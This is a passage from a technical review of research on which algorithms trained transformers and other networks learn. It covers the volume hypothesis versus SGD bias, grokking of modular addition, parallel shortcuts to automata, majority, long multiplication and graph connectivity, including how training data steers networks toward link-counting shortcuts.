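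Zhu and Chiang then changed the network so that the part of the score that depends on both $k$ and $j^2$ can no longer grow with $k$. This removed the stricter condition, and accuracy on inputs ten times the training length rose from 60 to 85 per cent. In 100 trained networks with the original design, those with smaller values of $\chi$ and $\ell$ tended to do better on longer inputs.

The success of this change is better evidence for the theory than the ranking of FIRST, MAJORITY and INDEX, since three tasks would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. But Zhu and Chiang also found a counterexample. When they gave the MAJORITY network position vectors made of sines and cosines, the fraction of solutions fell to about $1/(n^3\log n)$, which shrinks 2,000-fold between 10 and 100 bits, yet accuracy on long strings was 87.5 per cent, slightly higher than without the vectors.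 The fraction is also calculated for uniformly random weights, which is not how training samples them.

### Why the two papers disagree about FIRST

Kövér and colleagues prove that solutions for FIRST have measure zero in parameter space, while Zhu and Chiang prove that they fill a constant fraction of it. Both results are correct for the networks they cover.

The main difference is the factor of $\log n$ in the attention scores. Suppose that in a string of 1,000 bits, the first position scores 2 points higher than every other. Ordinary softmax gives it 0.7 per cent of the attention. If the scores are first multiplied by $\log n$, it gets 99.9 per cent. This scaling has the same effect as letting the attention weights grow with input length, which Kövér and colleagues do not allow.

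The position vectors matter too. In Zhu and Chiang's network they grow without limit, so the farther a position is from the first, the more clearly the two can be told apart, whereas Kövér and colleagues' proof needs bounded position vectors. When Zhu and Chiang used sines and cosines, which are bounded, the volume for FIRST dropped to zero and accuracy on long strings fell to 55 per cent, even with the scaling. With sines and cosines, position 45 has almost the same vector as position 1, because 44 radians is very close to a whole number of turns.

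Zhu and Chiang's definition also allows different weights at each length, while Kövér and colleagues keep the weights fixed as the length grows. This makes no difference for FIRST, because Zhu and Chiang's proof uses one region of weights that works at all sufficiently large lengths.

Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute MAJORITY at every length have positive volume. This is false for Zhu and Chiang's network, because such weights must be among the solutions for each length $n$, and the volume of those solutions tends to zero as $n$ grows. The conjecture remains open for transformers with layer normalisation, the kind Kövér and colleagues had in mind.

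### Does SGD prefer simple functions, or are there more of them?

One explanation for why trained networks tend to compute simple functions is that SGD steers towards them. The other, the *volume hypothesis*, is that weights that fit the training data and also work on new data fill far more of the parameter space than weights that fit only the training data, so almost any search would end up there.

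Researchers test the volume hypothesis with *guess-and-check*, which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data. This amounts to drawing one network from the Bayesian posterior over weights. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis therefore makes similar predictions to the theory that SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling.

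Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, after finding that guess-and-check did about as well on new data as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein disagreed in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), attributing the earlier result to details of the initialisation and the loss. They found that making networks wider improved the results of SGD but not those of random networks that fit the data. Making networks deeper affected both similarly, which suggests that the effect of depth comes from the architecture. Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for the volume hypothesis, using a method from molecular dynamics to estimate how many networks reach each level of performance.

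Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that these studies used different amounts of data. Guessing weights at random quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows, so Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues had used many more. Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of intermediate size, using image classifiers with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favours combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. They inferred how common each combination is from how strongly the algorithm had to favour or avoid it to visit all combinations equally often.

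The table gives results for their basic network. "Typical fit" is the most common test accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly.

| Training images | Digits: typical fit | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical fit | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

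Gradient descent's advantage shrank from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 for digits and 9 for clothing. It also shrank in most of the other comparisons, though not at every step. This partly reconciles the earlier studies, but even with 600 images gradient descent is clearly better than a typical fit, so volume alone does not explain its success.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies a simplified setting in which a network multiplies several weight matrices to reconstruct a simple matrix from a limited number of measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, guess-and-check, which draws random weights until some fit the measurements, becomes no better than drawing random weights and ignoring the data. The entries of the product behave more and more like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them gives less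 and less information about the others. Gradient descent is known to do well on this task, so here it provably has a helpful bias of its own.

In a network with no nonlinear functions and a normalised product of weight matrices, guess-and-check provably improves with depth until it is perfect. This is because a product of many random matrices is close to a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the same row, so most random settings of the weights already have the right kind of structure.

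SGD can also be biased towards some solutions over others with the same average loss. In Arditi and colleagues' example, all points on the curve $w_1w_2=1$ have the same average loss, but SGD drifts along the curve until both weights are 1 or both are −1. At those points the gradients for single examples are smallest on average, so random batches disturb the weights least. Every point on the curve computes the same function, so the experiment shows that SGD is biased towards certain weights but doesn't show that it is biased towards simpler functions.

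None of these guess-and-check studies covers sequence tasks. For transformers on bit strings, the best evidence supports the volume explanation, because random transformers already have low sensitivity before training. But volume can explain only which solution a search will probably find once it fits the data. Guess-and-check eventually finds a fit if one exists, whereas Altabaa and colleagues' transformers never fitted their parity data. By contrast, in Barak and colleagues' experiments on sparse parity, SGD moved steadily towards solutions instead of searching at random, even though those solutions are rare.

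### How many examples guess-and-check needs

If solutions fill enough of the space, guess-and-check needs only a moderate number of examples. Suppose random weights compute the target with probability $p$. The search then tries about $1/p$ networks before it succeeds, and the training data must rule out the bad ones. A network that errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $N$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, so about $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough. That is about 1,400 examples if $p$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent.

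Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, use programs in the counting language C-RASP to estimate $p$ for transformers. A short program compiles into a small transformer, the *narrow teacher*. A larger transformer computes the same function if some of its weights copy the teacher's and others are zero, which keeps the rest of the network from interfering. If each weight can take $Q$ values and $M$ weights have to be exactly right, $p$ is at least $Q^{-M}$. $M$ grows in proportion to the large transformer's depth times its width, while the transformer's total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

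One of their examples is checking whether parentheses are balanced, which takes a program of seven operations and nine variables. For a transformer with seven layers, vectors of 512 entries and 256 possible values per weight, $M$ is about 332,000, even with an unspecified constant in the formula set to zero. With that $M$, an error of 1 per cent requires about 184 million examples. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe their bounds as preliminary and ran no experiments.

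The bounds also cover how much data is needed, not how long the search takes. In this example, the number of guesses that guess-and-check needs might be 800,000 digits long. The hand-built transformer for parity is also small, so the same kind of counting should give a finite sample bound for parity, but SGD struggles to learn it. The guarantee applies only to new strings from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not extend to longer strings.

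### A landscape without traps can still be hard to descend

Hard targets need not produce bad local minima, points where every small step increases the loss although better weights exist elsewhere. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* for tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs pair by pair up a tree. Each node multiplies entries of the vectors it receives and sums the products with adjustable weights. Such a network can represent the parity of any subset of its inputs, so Kearns's theorem on statistical queries applies to it.

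Furman and colleagues prove that if the network can represent the target, every local minimum is a perfect solution, provided that no smaller weights compute the same function. If the starting weights meet this condition, gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it. Even when the condition fails, some path leads from any imperfect point to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. The proofs assume squared error averaged over all inputs. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

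They suggest that the difficulty comes from extremely flat saddle points. For the parity of $n$ bits, they consider the point where every weight is 1/2. There the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score of 1/2 on every string. Because parity depends on every bit, the output correlates with it only once all $n/2$ of the lowest nodes have changed, and the correlation is a product of those changes. Within a small distance $r$ of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times $r^{n/2+1}$. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, that is $10^{-17}$ times the constant, which is too small to detect in ordinary computer arithmetic.

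This saddle could stop gradient descent even in a landscape with no bad local minima, but the proof does not show that training passes near it. Kearns's theorem also concerns a different problem, that of finding an unknown subset of the bits, whereas the saddle appears even when the target is the parity of all of them.

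## What trained networks turn out to compute

To find out what procedure a trained network carries out, researchers look for patterns in its weights, read off intermediate results, and change parts of the computation to see how the output responds. For several tasks with well-known textbook algorithms, they found that the networks used a different procedure.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo $p$ means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by $p$. On a clock face, where $p=12$, 10 + 3 gives 1. The textbook method is to add as usual and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more.

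In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They gave it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The transformer soon fitted its training pairs perfectly but did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delay in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

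The trained network places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. On a clock, the number 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 sits at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is the same as 30 degrees, the place of the number 1. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them as in the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb,$$

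where $w=2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

With one circle, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. In the clock example, the correct answer, 1, scores 1.00, while 0 and 2 each score 0.87. A second circle with $k=5$ puts neighbouring numbers 150 degrees apart, so 0 and 2 score −0.87 there. When the network adds the two scores, the correct answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1. Modulo 113, a single circle would give the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015. The trained transformer used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

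Five cosines, each with a different frequency, account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Deleting any one of these frequencies from the outputs clearly worsened the network's performance, while deleting everything except these five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could trace when it had formed. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the network was making steady progress, as with sparse parity. Deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, so it was coming to rely on them. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after pass 9,400, as the memorised solution faded.

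The delay depended on the training set-up. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. This favours the circle method, which needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, their networks never generalised, and with enough training data there was no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

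*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory of how the frequencies emerge. A neuron that starts with a single frequency keeps it, its phases (the starting points of its waves) align, and the frequencies compete with one another.

### What later work revised

The identities above require the network to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids this multiplication by averaging the two points on the circle. For 10 and 3 on a clock, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The paper calls this method the Pizza, because it works inside the circle, and the original one the Clock.

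The Pizza fails when the two points are opposite each other. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 8 and 2, although the sums modulo 12 are 0 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem. In a network trained modulo 59, one circle alone gave 33 per cent accuracy and three gave 91 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm in transformers whose attention was fixed to be uniform, and what looked like the Clock algorithm in those with ordinary attention. A small design change seemed to determine which algorithm the network learned. Two papers with mostly the same authors dispute this.

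In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind. They grouped by frequency the neurons after the attention layer and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, the inputs to a group formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

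In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. For example, a number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine its remainder after division by 12. For 10 + 3, both remainders are 1, and 1 is the only answer modulo 12 that fits. Because 113 is prime, a calculation modulo 113 can't be split this way. But each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the groups for several frequencies overlap only at the correct answer.

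This account also explains why so few frequencies are enough, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By McCracken and colleagues' theorem, for modulus 113, four random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of at least 0.4 over every other answer with probability at least one half. For modulus 10,000, eight frequencies give a lead of at least 0.8.

The revisions concern how the network combines its two inputs. The circles and the small set of frequencies have held up, and they also appear in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features in an image generator that had learned, again after a delay, to add numbers shown as pictures.

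For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier studies had found a mixture of all frequencies instead of just a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent complexity came from the analysis, which had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the zeroth, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 6 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 4, to get 7. The powers repeat every six steps, so the seventh power equals the first, which is 3. This matches the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. When the numbers are listed in order of their exponents, the trained transformer again uses only a few frequencies.

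### Parallel shortcuts to automata

Finite automata can show how a network handles long sequences, unlike modular addition, which has only two inputs and a finite table of answers. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, and the current state and input symbol together determine the next state. Parity needs two states, and composing permutations of five objects needs 120. The textbook method updates the state one symbol at a time, which would take a transformer about one layer per symbol.

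Liu, Ash and colleagues (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022) studied solutions with far fewer layers than the input has symbols. They call any such solution a shortcut, even if it is always correct, so "parallel shortcut" is a clearer name here. One example is the doubling scheme described earlier, which works for every automaton.

The constant-depth shortcuts for solvable automata come from a 1960s theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes. They proved that every solvable automaton splits into two kinds of simple parts: counters that restart after reaching a fixed number, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. One layer can simulate either kind, so the number of layers depends on the number of states and not on the length of the sequence.

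Some automata need even fewer layers. One example tracks the position of a walker on a row of squares who moves left or right and stays put when a wall is in the way. Two layers are enough, however long the row or the walk. In Liu and colleagues' construction, the network finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the moves since then. In a transformer trained on this task, they found attention heads that also picked out the most recent wall.

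"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports training transformers with 1 to 16 layers to predict the states of 19 automata after every symbol in random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, including the permutations of five objects, the best of 20 runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. So gradient descent can find parallel shortcuts, though not reliably, since results varied widely between runs and accuracy sometimes fell again as training went on.

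Parity was among the 19 tasks, although Chiang and Cholak's transformers had never learned it. The results probably differ because Liu and colleagues gave the network the running parity after every bit, while Chiang and Cholak gave one label for the whole string. The early labels depend on only a few bits, so a network can learn them first. Another result also fits this explanation: when Liu and colleagues hid most of the intermediate states for permutations of five objects, the transformers could fail to find a good solution.

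The parity networks were also much less general than their test scores suggested. In random strings of 100 bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s, accuracy fell, and the errors came on strings whose counts had been rare in training. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer strings. Both results would be expected if the network counts the 1s and then looks up whether that count is odd. The counting would work for any string, but the network would learn the lookup only for counts it had seen.

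So this solution is also a shortcut in the earlier sense. Its errors at that length come from the incomplete lookup, since a parallel method with a complete lookup would be correct there.

### How language models track permutations

A later study, *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, identified the parallel method for permutations in more detail. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models on a million lists of 100 permutations. Some models had already been trained on ordinary text, and others started from random weights. The task was to give the arrangement after each permutation, with three objects in one version and five in the other.

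Li and colleagues first worked out how several candidate algorithms would show up in a model's internal vectors. A model that applied the permutations one at a time would have computed the arrangement after one more permutation at each layer. A model that combined permutations in groups would double the length of the groups at each layer. To tell these apart, they trained simple classifiers to read the arrangement from the vectors at each layer. They also ran the model on a list with a different first permutation, replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the original list, and checked whether this restored the original answer.

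The successful models used one of two methods. One is the *associative* method, which is the doubling scheme, in which seven layers can cover a list of 100.

The other method first determines whether the final arrangement is an even or an odd permutation. In models that use it, some attention heads in the early layers attend mainly to the odd permutations in the list. The later layers work out the rest by combining stretches of the list, as in the associative method. Three objects have six arrangements, three even and three odd. The model's internal vectors for these arrangements form a triangular prism, with the even arrangements at one end and the odd ones at the other.

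Li and colleagues found no model that worked step by step or used the constant-depth method that exists in theory for three objects. Their tests can rule out a method more firmly than they can confirm one, because a different computation could produce the same test results.

Both kinds of model were perfectly accurate on lists up to roughly the length of those in training, and their accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. The associative models usually stayed accurate on longer lists than the others did. In the other models, the even-or-odd part of the answer stayed correct on longer lists than the full answer did.

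Which method a model learned depended more on its family and starting weights than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and even-or-odd methods. Pythia models tended towards the associative method if they had already been trained on text, and towards the even-or-odd method if they had not. In some cases the order of the training data alone determined the method. Li and colleagues could also steer which method a model learned by training it on another task first. Models first trained to predict only even or odd then learned the even-or-odd method, while randomly initialised models first trained to continue sequences with simple statistical patterns always learned the associative method.

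### Comparing a compiled algorithm with a learned one

Researchers can also write a known algorithm directly into a network's weights and compare the result with what training produces. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) did this for graph attention networks in *Mind The Gap*. These networks resemble transformers, but each point in a graph attends only to the points it is linked to, and the same layer runs repeatedly.

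They compared three algorithms. Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting point, one ring of neighbours at a time. Bellman–Ford finds the shortest routes by repeatedly updating each point's distance from the start, using its neighbours' distances. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backtracks and tries the next. The first two can process many points at once, but researchers believe depth-first search is inherently sequential.

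On graphs of the sizes used in training, networks scored about 99 per cent for all three. The table shows the average accuracy on larger graphs.

| Training data | Breadth-first | Bellman–Ford | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the algorithm's intermediate steps | 94.8% | 86.6% | 11.8% |
| Breadth-first steps listed one point at a time | 92.9% | – | – |
| Only the essential depth-first steps | – | – | 11.7% |
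| No intermediate steps | 98.7% | 90.1% | 16.5% |

The second and third rows test two simpler explanations. Depth-first search normally has longer and more complicated lists of steps, but making the breadth-first lists longer or the depth-first lists simpler hardly changed the results. Saldyt and Kambhampati take this as support for their hypothesis that gradient descent is best at learning parallel algorithms, meaning those that circuits of polynomial size and small depth can run.

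Three algorithms are limited evidence for such a general claim. All three were learnable at the input sizes seen in training, so the comparison is about which solutions also work on larger inputs. Parallelism also doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is easy to learn, since transformers struggle to learn parity even though it is in TC0.

Even the networks that scored well on breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford did not carry out those algorithms. Their attention resembled that of the networks with compiled weights only in the first few steps, and they predicted the algorithm's intermediate steps well only near the beginning. A network's accuracy had little relation to how closely it followed the textbook algorithm. In some runs, further training also moved the compiled weights away from the correct solution.

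Saldyt and Kambhampati point to a similar result in Shaw and colleagues' work with the ALTA compiler. One compiled program computes parity by going through the bits in order, and it works on inputs of any length. The trained transformers instead behaved like a program that adds up the bits and takes the remainder after dividing by two.

### MAJORITY

Majority is a useful test case because it has a simple hand-built solution, uniform attention followed by a threshold. Training can still find a different solution.

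In a small experiment from 2026, a transformer with one layer, one attention head, a single number per symbol and no information about position was trained to find the majority bit in 11-bit strings. With Adam, all ten runs gave perfect accuracy on 301-bit strings, while plain SGD did no better than chance. Each bit attended about three times as strongly to a bit of the same value as to one of the opposite value.

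For 11010, a position with a 1 then gives $9/11$ of its attention to 1s, and a position with a 0 gives $1/3$ of its attention to 1s. The average attention to 1s over the five positions is 0.62, compared with 0.60 under uniform attention. The uneven attention increases the majority's share, but the average is still above one half exactly when 1s are in the majority. These weights are therefore an algorithmic solution, correct at every odd length, and fairly close to the one theorists wrote down.

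On strings of even length, average accuracy was 71 per cent when ties were labelled 0 and 96 per cent when ties were left out. One possible reason for the difference is that a tie gives an average of exactly one half, so training pushes the threshold above one half, into a gap that narrows as strings get longer. The same narrowing shrinks the share of correct weights in Zhu and Chiang's calculation.

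*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic via Gradient Descent* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) does not contradict these results, because it studies a different task and an unusual form of training. The label is the majority of $k$ hidden bits out of $d$, where $k$ is a fixed fraction of $d$. Whenever the gradient differs by more than a small tolerance from its average over all possible hidden sets, the learner receives the average instead. The paper proves that after polynomially many steps, any differentiable model still has a squared error close to 1, no better than always answering 0.

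The theorem is false as stated. Suppose half the bits are hidden. The majority of all $d$ bits then agrees with the majority of the hidden bits on about 75 per cent of long strings. A model that answers +1/2 or −1/2 according to the overall majority therefore has a squared error of about 0.75 before any training.

The mistake is in the lemma that, for nearly every string, almost exactly half of the possible hidden sets have a majority of 1s. For example, if 5,050 of the bits in a 10,000-bit string are 1s, which is a typical imbalance, about 85 per cent of the sets of 5,000 positions have at least as many 1s as 0s.

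Hidden majority is also much easier than hidden parity to learn by ordinary gradient descent. Each hidden bit correlates with the label on its own, with a correlation of about 0.11 when there are 50 hidden bits, and the other bits are uncorrelated with the label. In staircase theory, the task therefore has a leap of 1.

*Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025), a follow-up, proves a positive result for yet another task. A simple attention model can find the hidden bits in a restricted version of the problem that combines only two inputs at a time, when training also supplies the correct intermediate values. Neither paper gives a reason to doubt that transformers can learn ordinary majority, as they did in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments.

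### Multiplying long numbers

Ordinary multiplication of long numbers is harder for transformers than any of the modular tasks, partly because a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many input digits. In long multiplication of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on ten of the sixteen single-digit products, some only through carries.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply through *implicit chain of thought*, in which a model is first trained to write out intermediate steps, and these are then gradually removed from the training data until it gives the answer directly. The model had learned the long-range connections between digits that multiplication requires, but transformers given standard training on the answers did not. Suitable weights therefore exist, and the difficulty is finding them through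 training. The paper also shows that building the right kind of preference into training can overcome this difficulty.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to how the problem is written down. In a single line of digits, those that have to interact can be far apart. Arranging the products of single digits in a two-dimensional grid makes each step of long multiplication involve only neighbouring cells. A network that repeats one local rule on this grid needs just 321 adjustable numbers. The grid removes the long-range connections instead of teaching a transformer to find them, and someone who already knows how long multiplication works has to choose this layout.

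## How training data decides between an algorithm and a shortcut

Training examples can decide which method a network learns, as they did for Li and colleagues' language models. Research on graphs and compositions explains in more detail how this happens. The fullest account is for graph connectivity, the task of telling whether a path joins two given points.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points, in which each possible link had a probability of 0.08. The model received a table of the links and predicted whether a path connected each pair of points. A graph counted as correct only if the predictions for all pairs were right.

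By this strict measure, the networks were almost perfect on new random graphs but scored close to zero on graphs made of either two separate chains of ten points or two separate cliques (groups in which every point links to every other). Each network had trained on a billion graphs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failures. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

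### How far each layer reaches

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified network called a *disentangled transformer*. It consists only of attention layers, uses ReLU in place of softmax, and appends each layer's result to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them:

$$h_\ell=\Big[\,h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big)\,h_{\ell-1}\Big].$$

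Here $n$ is the number of points and $W_\ell$ contains the trainable weights of layer $\ell$. Each point starts with a vector that contains its label and a list of its neighbours, which includes the point itself.

Suppose that every $W_\ell$ is the identity matrix. In the first layer, two points have a positive attention score if their lists overlap, which happens when they are at most two links apart. Each point copies the lists of the points it attends to, and those lists extend one link further, so its own list then covers every point within three links. In the second layer, lists that reach three links overlap when their points are at most six links apart, and copying adds another three links, which makes nine. In general, $L$ layers reach a distance of $3^L$.

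In matrix terms, the network computes powers of the table of links $A$. The entry of $A^k$ for two points counts the $k$-step walks between them, including walks that pause at a point, so it is positive exactly when the points are at most $k$ links apart. Each layer turns $A^m$ into $A^{3m}$.

Ye and colleagues also prove that no other weights do better, provided none are negative. Contributions to a score then cannot cancel each other. Suppose some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected points in some graph. A part of that graph with at most $4\cdot3^{L-1}$ points is enough to produce the error, so the error also occurs in a new graph made of a copy of this part and a separate path of length $3^L+1$. If no layer ever makes such an error, information travels only along links, and its range at most triples with each layer. The two ends of a path of length $3^L+1$ then get a score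 of zero, although they are connected.

Ye and colleagues call $3^L$ the network's *capacity*. In their experiments, simplified networks were more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 links apart with two layers, and up to 27 with three. They became unreliable beyond those distances, even though training allowed negative weights. An ordinary two-layer transformer also became unreliable beyond 9 links.

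A chain of ten points has nine links, so two layers had enough capacity for the chains on which the networks failed. The networks' size doesn't explain the failure.

### Matrix powers and link counts

Renumbering the points of a graph doesn't change which of them are connected. If each layer of the simplified network respects this symmetry and has no negative weights, its weight matrix must consist of blocks of the form $aI+bJ$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones.

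The term $aI$ compares two points' lists entry by entry and counts what they have in common. This is the part that computes matrix powers. The term $bJ$ adds up each list separately and multiplies the totals, so it uses only how many links each point has. For the cliques and chains, the first layer would compute these values:

| Pair of points | Entries in common | Product of list lengths |
|---|---|---|
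| In the same clique | 10 | 100 |
| In different cliques | 0 | 100 |
| Next to each other inside a chain | 2 | 9 |
| Inside different chains | 0 | 9 |

The last column is the same whether or not the points are connected. But in a random graph, counting links is a useful shortcut, because two points that each have many links probably both belong to the largest connected group. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues had suspected that their transformers used the same shortcut.

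In the experiments, training brought the networks' weights close to this form, even though the weights started out random and nothing forced them into it. Ye and colleagues could therefore measure how much of a trained network belonged to each part.

### The competition in the gradient

Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the probability the network gives to points $i$ and $j$ being connected, and let $D_{ij}$ be the rate at which their score rises as the link-counting part grows. With the loss that Ye and colleagues analyse, the average loss changes at a rate proportional to

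$$E\Bigg[\sum_{i,j\text{ unconnected}}D_{ij}\;-\sum_{i,j\text{ connected}}\frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\Bigg].$$

Gradient descent shrinks the link-counting part of the network if its loss gradient is positive and grows it if the gradient is negative. Each unconnected pair whose score would rise if this part grew pushes it to shrink. Each connected pair pushes it to grow, with a strength that depends on how badly the network underestimates the connection. If the network gives a connected pair a probability of 0.99, that pair's push is multiplied by about 0.01. At a probability of 0.01, the multiplier is 99, so one badly missed connection can outweigh dozens of unconnected pairs.

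Early in training, the network underestimates most connections, and both the matrix-powering part and the link-counting part grow. In an experiment with a one-layer network and graphs of eight points, this phase lasted about 200 of the 10,000 training steps. Once the matrix-powering part detects the connected pairs within its range, those pairs stop strengthening the link-counting part, while unconnected pairs keep weakening it.

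The matrix-powering part gives connected pairs beyond the network's capacity a score of zero, however large its weights become. Only the link-counting part can raise these pairs' scores, so training on them keeps strengthening that part, which also raises the scores of many unconnected pairs.

The theorems make only some of this precise. One shows that the link-counting part must vanish wherever training settles, if the downward push outweighs the upward push there. The theorem assumes this balance and doesn't establish what proportion of graphs within capacity would guarantee it. The opposite result, that a graph beyond capacity makes the link-counting part grow, applies only to graphs whose points are all connected. Such graphs are rare in the main experiment, because at a link probability of 0.08 fewer than 3 per cent of 20-point graphs are connected. Most graphs beyond capacity there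 have one long connected group and some separate points, so they push the link-counting part both up and down.

### Training within capacity

The remedy is to leave graphs that the network cannot solve out of the training data. For the one-layer network, whose capacity is 3, Ye and colleagues kept only graphs in which no connected points were more than three links apart. The matrix-powering part then made up nearly all of the weights. For an ordinary two-layer transformer, they set the limit at nine links. The network then solved the separate chains, which it had failed to do after training on unrestricted graphs. It also did better on the cliques.

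The selection doesn't have to be perfect. A simplified network trained on data with a small share of pairs beyond capacity still solved every chain graph in the test whenever the matrix-powering part accounted for more than about 90 per cent of the weights' squared size.

Removing too many graphs also hurt performance. When no connected points in the training graphs were more than two links apart, the one-layer network could handle chains of length 2 but not of length 3, even though both were within its capacity. When the limit was four links, it struggled with both. It did best when the limit matched its capacity of three links.

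The failure of deeper networks is harder to explain. In a graph of 20 points, connected points are at most 19 links apart, while a three-layer network has a capacity of 27. No training graph exceeds the network's capacity, so the lasting push towards counting links should disappear. Yet Ye and colleagues' deeper transformers also failed on the chains and cliques. Ye and colleagues suggest that a network needs examples right at its capacity. The one-layer experiments support this, but their gradient theorems don't explain why.

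### Shorter problems as a ladder

Ye and colleagues changed what a network learned by removing examples that were too hard. Adding easier examples can also help, even when the network can represent the solution to the hardest ones. The staged training mentioned earlier, from *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, is one case. Its task combines information in the input with facts the network has to learn. For example, a text might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a reader also has to know that quarterback is a position in football.

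In the formal task, the input gives $k$ permutations $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ of $N$ objects and a starting object $x$. Between them come $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, which are the same in every example. The answer is

$$f_\pi(\sigma,x)=\sigma_k\pi_k\cdots\sigma_2\pi_2\,\sigma_1\pi_1(x),$$

read from right to left. A transformer with $\log_2k+1$ layers can represent this function by the doubling method, if $k$ is a power of two. Learning is harder than in the earlier tasks with permutations, because the network has to discover the hidden permutations as well as apply them.

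Suppose that a learner guesses hidden permutations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_k$, and that $\rho_i$ sends $a_i$ of the objects to the right place. By chance alone, the guess would give the right answer in one case out of $N$. The paper calculates exactly how much better it does:

$$P\big[f_\pi=f_\rho\big]-\frac1N=\frac{N-1}{N}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{a_i-1}{N-1}.$$

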